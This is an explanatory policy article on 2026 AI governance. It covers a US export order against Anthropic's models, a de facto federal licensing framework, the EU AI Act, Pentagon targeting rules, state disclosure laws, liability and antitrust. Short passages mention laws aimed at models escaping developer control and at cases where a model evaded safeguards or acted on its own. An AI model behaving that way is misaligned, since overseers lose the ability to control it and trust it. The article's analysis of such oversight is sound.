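Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is-informed letter", a notice that one company needs an export licence for something its competitors may still do without one. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models, or to give them to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. The law firm calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

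American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the letter covered foreigners living in the country as well as customers abroad. Most of Anthropic's customers had never had to prove their nationality. The company disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

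On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he noted that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that he withdrew the licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 30, 18 days after imposing it. Anthropic began restoring access on July 1.

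The government feared that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. A person close to Anthropic said that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved it before its release. If so, the approval did not protect the company. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

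The order gave the government a good deal of leverage over Anthropic, which took in about $183 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. If the two models had earned a tenth of that and no customer had switched to an older Claude model, 18 days without them would have cost the company about $330 million in revenue, more than the maximum value of its Pentagon contract. No public evidence connects the order to the Pentagon dispute, but an administration that can withdraw a company's best products by letter could also use that power to punish a supplier.

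Nationality also poorly predicts who will do harm. The letter shut out Estonian hospitals, but it would have let an American stalker keep his account if Anthropic could have confirmed his citizenship. Anthropic's own rule against companies under Chinese control is narrower and better fits the concern about military intelligence. The government never finished the rule that would have required cloud companies to check their foreign customers.

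### The "voluntary framework"

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on June 2, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order set up a voluntary process in which developers give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing* (Duque, 2026) describes the order as narrower than many in Washington had expected.

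The process soon looked less voluntary. On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a few organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it "voluntary" in name only, and an October article in Lawfare, a website on national security law, also describes a de facto licensing system.

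A developer may decline the review, but it knows that the Commerce Department could then send it a letter like the one Anthropic received, so the pressure to take part is much the same as under a licence. The developer gets less protection, though, because a licensing law would normally publish its criteria, set a deadline for decisions and allow an appeal. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the arrangement an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks that PYMNTS relayed. Anthropic doesn't object to government approval as such, but it wants the power to block unsafe releases to come from "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear", according to its statement in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

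As far as outsiders can tell, the export order and the framework both address foreign access and dangerous capabilities, mainly hacking. A developer whose model passed the government's review could still sell it to a police force that wanted to track protesters.

### What customers may do in the European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates uses much more directly. Since February 2, 2025, it has banned selling or using AI systems for a short list of practices: social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet, inferring people's race or political opinions from their bodies, and reading emotions at work or in schools (with some medical and safety exceptions). In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to ban tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever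 is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, 7% would be about $4.7 billion.

Two of the bans concern the police, and both have large exceptions. Police may not use AI to predict solely from profiling or personality traits that somebody will commit a crime, but they may use such a prediction alongside other facts about the person. They may not use it to scan faces in public places in real time, except to find a missing person or a suspect in certain serious crimes, or to prevent an imminent threat such as a terrorist attack.

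The Act allows other risky uses, including many in policing, hiring and credit, under certain conditions. For example, an integrator that builds Claude into a tool for assessing criminal evidence becomes the "provider" of a high-risk system and must test and document it. The police force that uses the tool is the "deployer". It must assess the effect on people's rights before first using the tool, follow the provider's instructions, have trained people oversee it and keep logs for at least six months. These duties would produce much of the evidence that developers lack when they sell through an integrator, but it would go to regulators and might not reach the developer.

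Most of these conditions were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as policing, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. A police force that buys such a tool today must obey the bans and ordinary data protection law, but not yet the Act's rules on logs and oversight.

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The Act would probably not have covered an Israeli military unit's use of Microsoft's AI services, even though the unit stored data in the Netherlands. EU governments had a legal as well as a political reason for this exemption, because the EU treaties leave national security to them. If a police force later used an exempt system for ordinary investigations,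 the Act would apply to that use.

### What the American military may do

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy that OpenAI's contract cites, defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive doesn't forbid these weapons, but it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and many of them need senior officials' approval before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need.

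The directive binds only the Pentagon, which can rewrite it. Congress requires the secretary to tell the defence committees about changes to the directive and about waivers. Software that only proposes targets falls outside the directive's review because it isn't a weapon. Claude reportedly suggested targets in Iran that officers then approved. The directive didn't require a review of those suggestions, though it may have required one for the weapons that struck the targets.

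In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put broader rules into its draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) explains that systems would need a way for operators to intervene, a fail-safe for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to record failures and near misses. The draft bans the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not its use in choosing nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban. It also encourages the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

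Records of target selection would help answer remaining questions about the Iran campaign, such as how often officers rejected a suggested target. But the office that would have to test these systems may not have enough staff, because the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

The committee drew largely on the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill tries to define "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the directive leaves vague. A weapon is at Level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to people, and at Level 2 if the risk would be moderate or high. These levels describe how dangerous the weapon is, but the bill doesn't specify how much more judgment an officer must exercise at Level 2.

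Its surveillance clause has a similar weakness. It forbids the Pentagon from using AI to track people in the United States without a warrant, "regardless of the origin of the data used". Alone, that wording would require the Pentagon to get a warrant before asking a model who attended a protest, even if it had bought the location records. But the clause exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". If government lawyers are right that buying the records is already lawful, the exemption could permit the search. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon has much the same problem.

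Some of the committee's other wording came from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill that would require human responsibility for every "use of force". The bill defines that as "kinetic" force, meaning physical attacks with weapons such as bombs and bullets, so a cyberattack on a hospital would probably not count.

The House committee's version deals with target lists more directly, by making the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change." Of the American proposals, this one would come closest to covering what Claude reportedly did in Iran.

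None of this was law in early December. An attempt to open debate on the Senate bill failed by 50 votes to 46 on July 14, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House text of December 8, U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), appears to be a compromise between the two chambers, because it comes with a joint explanatory statement, as such compromises usually do. Its titles on procurement and research keep narrower provisions, such as autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels and a trial of tools to secure AI data, but contain no section on human judgment or nuclear launch. Those rules may still be elsewhere in the bill, since the House committee had placed its own AI provisions much later, so it is uncertain whether the Senate committee's proposals will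 survive.

### What developers must disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that build the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act starts on January 1, 2027, with the same revenue threshold and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to the trade publication The Paypers. Fines under the act reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 starts at the same time and will also require an annual independent audit from 2028.

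None of these laws restricts a developer's choice of customers. They mainly concern disasters, such as a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government, so developers needn't plan for harm that the Pentagon does lawfully with their models.

SB 53 affects usage policies by requiring developers to publish a new frontier model's intended uses and any "generally applicable" restrictions on its use when they release it. A ban on surveillance that exempts one intelligence agency is arguably still generally applicable, so a developer could publish the ban without disclosing the exemption. Since August 2025, the EU has similarly required developers of general-purpose models to include their acceptable use policies in the technical documents they prepare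 for regulators and for companies that build on the models. But the EU doesn't specify what those policies must forbid.

State AI laws may not last, either. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, according to Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2025). The order can't repeal state laws; that would take a court or Congress. Congress left a proposal to override state AI laws out of the 2026 defence act after strong opposition from both parties, MeriTalk reported. Some proposals for overriding state laws would spare "generally applicable" ones, but the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* concludes that SB 53 would probably not qualify, because it singles out AI companies.

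The most detailed federal proposal is a bill that Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in October 2026. It would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. According to Vincent, they would have to disclose who can access their model weights, past break-ins, and cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted on its own. They would have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate. They would also have to report national security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours, and flaws or worrying behaviour within seven days of judging them serious.

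How many developers this would cover may depend on how officials value a contract. An award with a $200 million ceiling, like those of 2025, but only $30 million in actual orders would be well above the threshold if officials count the ceiling and well below it if they count the orders.

Because the reports go to the Pentagon, a developer that discovered the Pentagon using a model for unlawful surveillance would have no new body to report this to. A small change could fix this, such as requiring contractors to send evidence of unlawful use to the inspector general and the defence committees.

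### Who pays when a customer does harm

American law has no general rule that makes AI developers liable for what their customers do. Someone harmed by a customer can sue the developer for negligence, but must show that the developer owed a duty of care, breached it and caused the harm as a result. Courts are often reluctant to hold a supplier liable for someone else's crime unless the supplier could have foreseen it, so warnings matter a great deal. The woman who says she repeatedly told OpenAI that her former partner was using ChatGPT to stalk her has a stronger argument than someone whose attacker gave no sign of what he planned.

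Suing a developer for aiding a customer's wrongdoing is harder still. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a claim that Twitter had aided an Islamic State attack in Istanbul by letting the group use its service. The court required evidence of conscious and culpable participation, and Twitter had treated the group like any other user. By that reasoning, a developer that sells the same chatbot to everyone faces little risk of liability, but the risk is greater if it builds a special tool for a customer and knows what the tool is for.

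Military suppliers have extra protection from liability. In 1988 the Supreme Court considered the case of a Marine who drowned when his helicopter crashed and he couldn't open the escape hatch. It held that a contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about and the government didn't. A developer could try to use this defence if the Pentagon specified a model with minimal refusal rates. It is less clear whether the defence would cover an ordinary commercial model that the Pentagon bought. Families of people killed by airstrikes abroad also face other obstacles in American courts, including secrecy and the law's special treatment of combat.

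The EU's revised product liability directive makes it easier to bring claims over defective software, including AI, in products sold after December 9, 2026. An injured person must show a defect and the damage it caused, but not that the maker was careless. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. It would help a patient injured by a defective medical system much more than a man held overnight in a cell because software mistook him for somebody else. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

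Damages affect a developer's choice of customers only if they are large compared with the profit from the sale. Suppose a sale earns the developer $80 million in profit and will probably cause $300 million of harm. If victims recover a tenth of that from the developer, it pays $30 million and keeps $50 million. If they recovered about 27%, it would make no profit. A rule that made victims' claims easier to win could therefore stop the sale without a ban.

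### Due diligence after the cuts

In 2024 the EU adopted a directive that requires large companies to look for human rights abuses linked to their business and deal with them. In principle, this turns part of the voluntary UN method into law. In 2025 and 2026, lawmakers cut the directive back heavily. It now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover. The original thresholds were 1,000 employees and €450 million. It also covers non-EU companies with more than €1.5 billion in turnover within the EU. The cuts also removed a common EU rule on victims' claims and capped fines at 3% of worldwide turnover. Companies must comply from July 2029.

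The directive will probably cover the largest American developers. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would pass the threshold with less than 3% of its revenue coming from the EU. But the directive will do little about harmful customers even once it applies. It covers a company's suppliers and, on the sales side, mainly partners that distribute, transport or store its products on its behalf. It doesn't extend to what the final customer does. Anthropic might have to ask who mined the metals in its chips, but not whether a police force was using Claude to track journalists. The 2024 text already had this limit, so the cuts didn't cause it.

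### When a shared red line becomes an illegal agreement

American antitrust law makes it risky for developers to agree among themselves to refuse a sale that is otherwise legal. The Sherman Act, the main antitrust law, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic promised one another never to sell models for mass surveillance, they would be agreeing to limit what a buyer could get from any of them. A company acting alone may generally choose its customers, so Anthropic was free to refuse the Pentagon's terms.

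Two Supreme Court cases show that a good cause does little to excuse an agreement among competitors under antitrust law. In 1978 the court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their pay. AI developers who agreed to forbid the same use would be giving up revenue rather than raising their fees, so a court might well treat them more leniently. But the court rejected the engineers' defence, which rested on essentially the same concern that AI researchers have, that competition makes companies careless.

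Plaintiffs can prove an agreement between competitors without a signed document. Competitors may lawfully copy one another, but a court can infer a secret deal if they all do something that would make sense for each of them only if the others did it too. Refusing a $200 million contract that a rival would gladly take seems to fit this description. Developers can reduce the risk of that inference by deciding separately, recording their own reasons and not discussing particular customers with competitors.

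On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on a related theory. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. The suit concerns the pace of development, not the choice of customers, and public statements on policy are weak evidence of an agreement. Even so, being sued over public statements about safety will make companies more cautious about discussing it in private. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work needn't wait for one.

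A red line aimed at the Pentagon would carry an additional risk because the customer would be the government, whose Justice Department enforces antitrust law. The government can claim three times its losses. If it had to pay $50 million more for a substitute, the developers could owe it $150 million.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators. That seems a sensible compromise, because a broad exemption could shelter agreements to fix prices or keep out new competitors, whereas guidance could specify that companies may share test results and information about attacks but not lists of customers. Guidance would be less useful for red lines, because agreeing to refuse the same customers is close to the conduct that antitrust law most clearly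 forbids.

Developers may lobby Congress together, since American courts generally protect joint lobbying even for laws that would restrict competition. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore campaign together for a ban on AI-assisted mass surveillance, although agreeing between themselves to follow the same ban might violate antitrust law.

### Legislation instead of private contracts

A law would also address the Pentagon's main complaint about Anthropic, that a private company was setting rules for an elected government's army. If Congress set the limit, the company would have no veto, and no supplier could bargain away the rule protecting the people affected. Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urges Congress to put such limits into the 2027 defence bill. A law can also bind every American supplier and integrator, so a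 customer refused by one company couldn't simply turn to an American rival. The customer could still use a foreign supplier or downloaded model weights, unless the law restricted the customer's use as well as the sale.

Legislation can also settle some disputes before they become urgent, such as whether a warship may let AI choose which incoming missiles to shoot down. The Coons–Reed bill exempts operator-supervised systems that fire at objects, not people, to stop sudden or massed attacks, so a captain could use such a system without calling Anthropic.

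One good argument for private contracts is that they can change faster than laws. OpenAI amended its surveillance clause within days of the public's complaints, while the EU's rules for police AI will take effect more than three years after lawmakers adopted them. Laws also become outdated quickly. Under the Coons–Reed bill, a review stays valid for three years, and a "substantially similar variant" of an approved system doesn't need a new review, but AI developers release new models every few months. If officials treated each new model as a variant of the last, the military could use a system nobody had reviewed.

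Compliance costs fall hardest on small companies. If a law costs each developer $5 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue spends 1% of its revenue on compliance, while Anthropic would spend less than 0.01%. The state laws partly avoid this by exempting smaller developers. Stratfor raises a broader concern that restrictions on releasing models could slow American developers and help Chinese ones sell abroad. That concern applies much more to orders such as the one in June than to a ban on domestic surveillance, which would drive away few foreign customers.

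The military objection is the most serious, because a rule that seems sensible in peacetime may lead to more deaths in a war. The Coons–Reed bill includes exceptions meant to address this. The Pentagon could use a weapon without continuous human supervision if the secretary found it safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives, and if no defence committee of Congress objected within 30 days. That could be too long in a fast-moving war, but too many exceptions would let the Pentagon do whatever it already wanted to do. Congress could shorten the wait in an emergency and require a full report afterwards.

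Congress may also pass a law weaker than a developer's own rules. If it expressly allowed the military to analyse purchased location records, Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance would have less political support, though the company could still refuse to sell. To protect the people at the protest, Congress would have to require a warrant to search those records and leave out the exception for otherwise lawful activities. The Pentagon's lawyers would still interpret that rule first, but a judge could overrule them if somebody learned of the search and had the right to sue.
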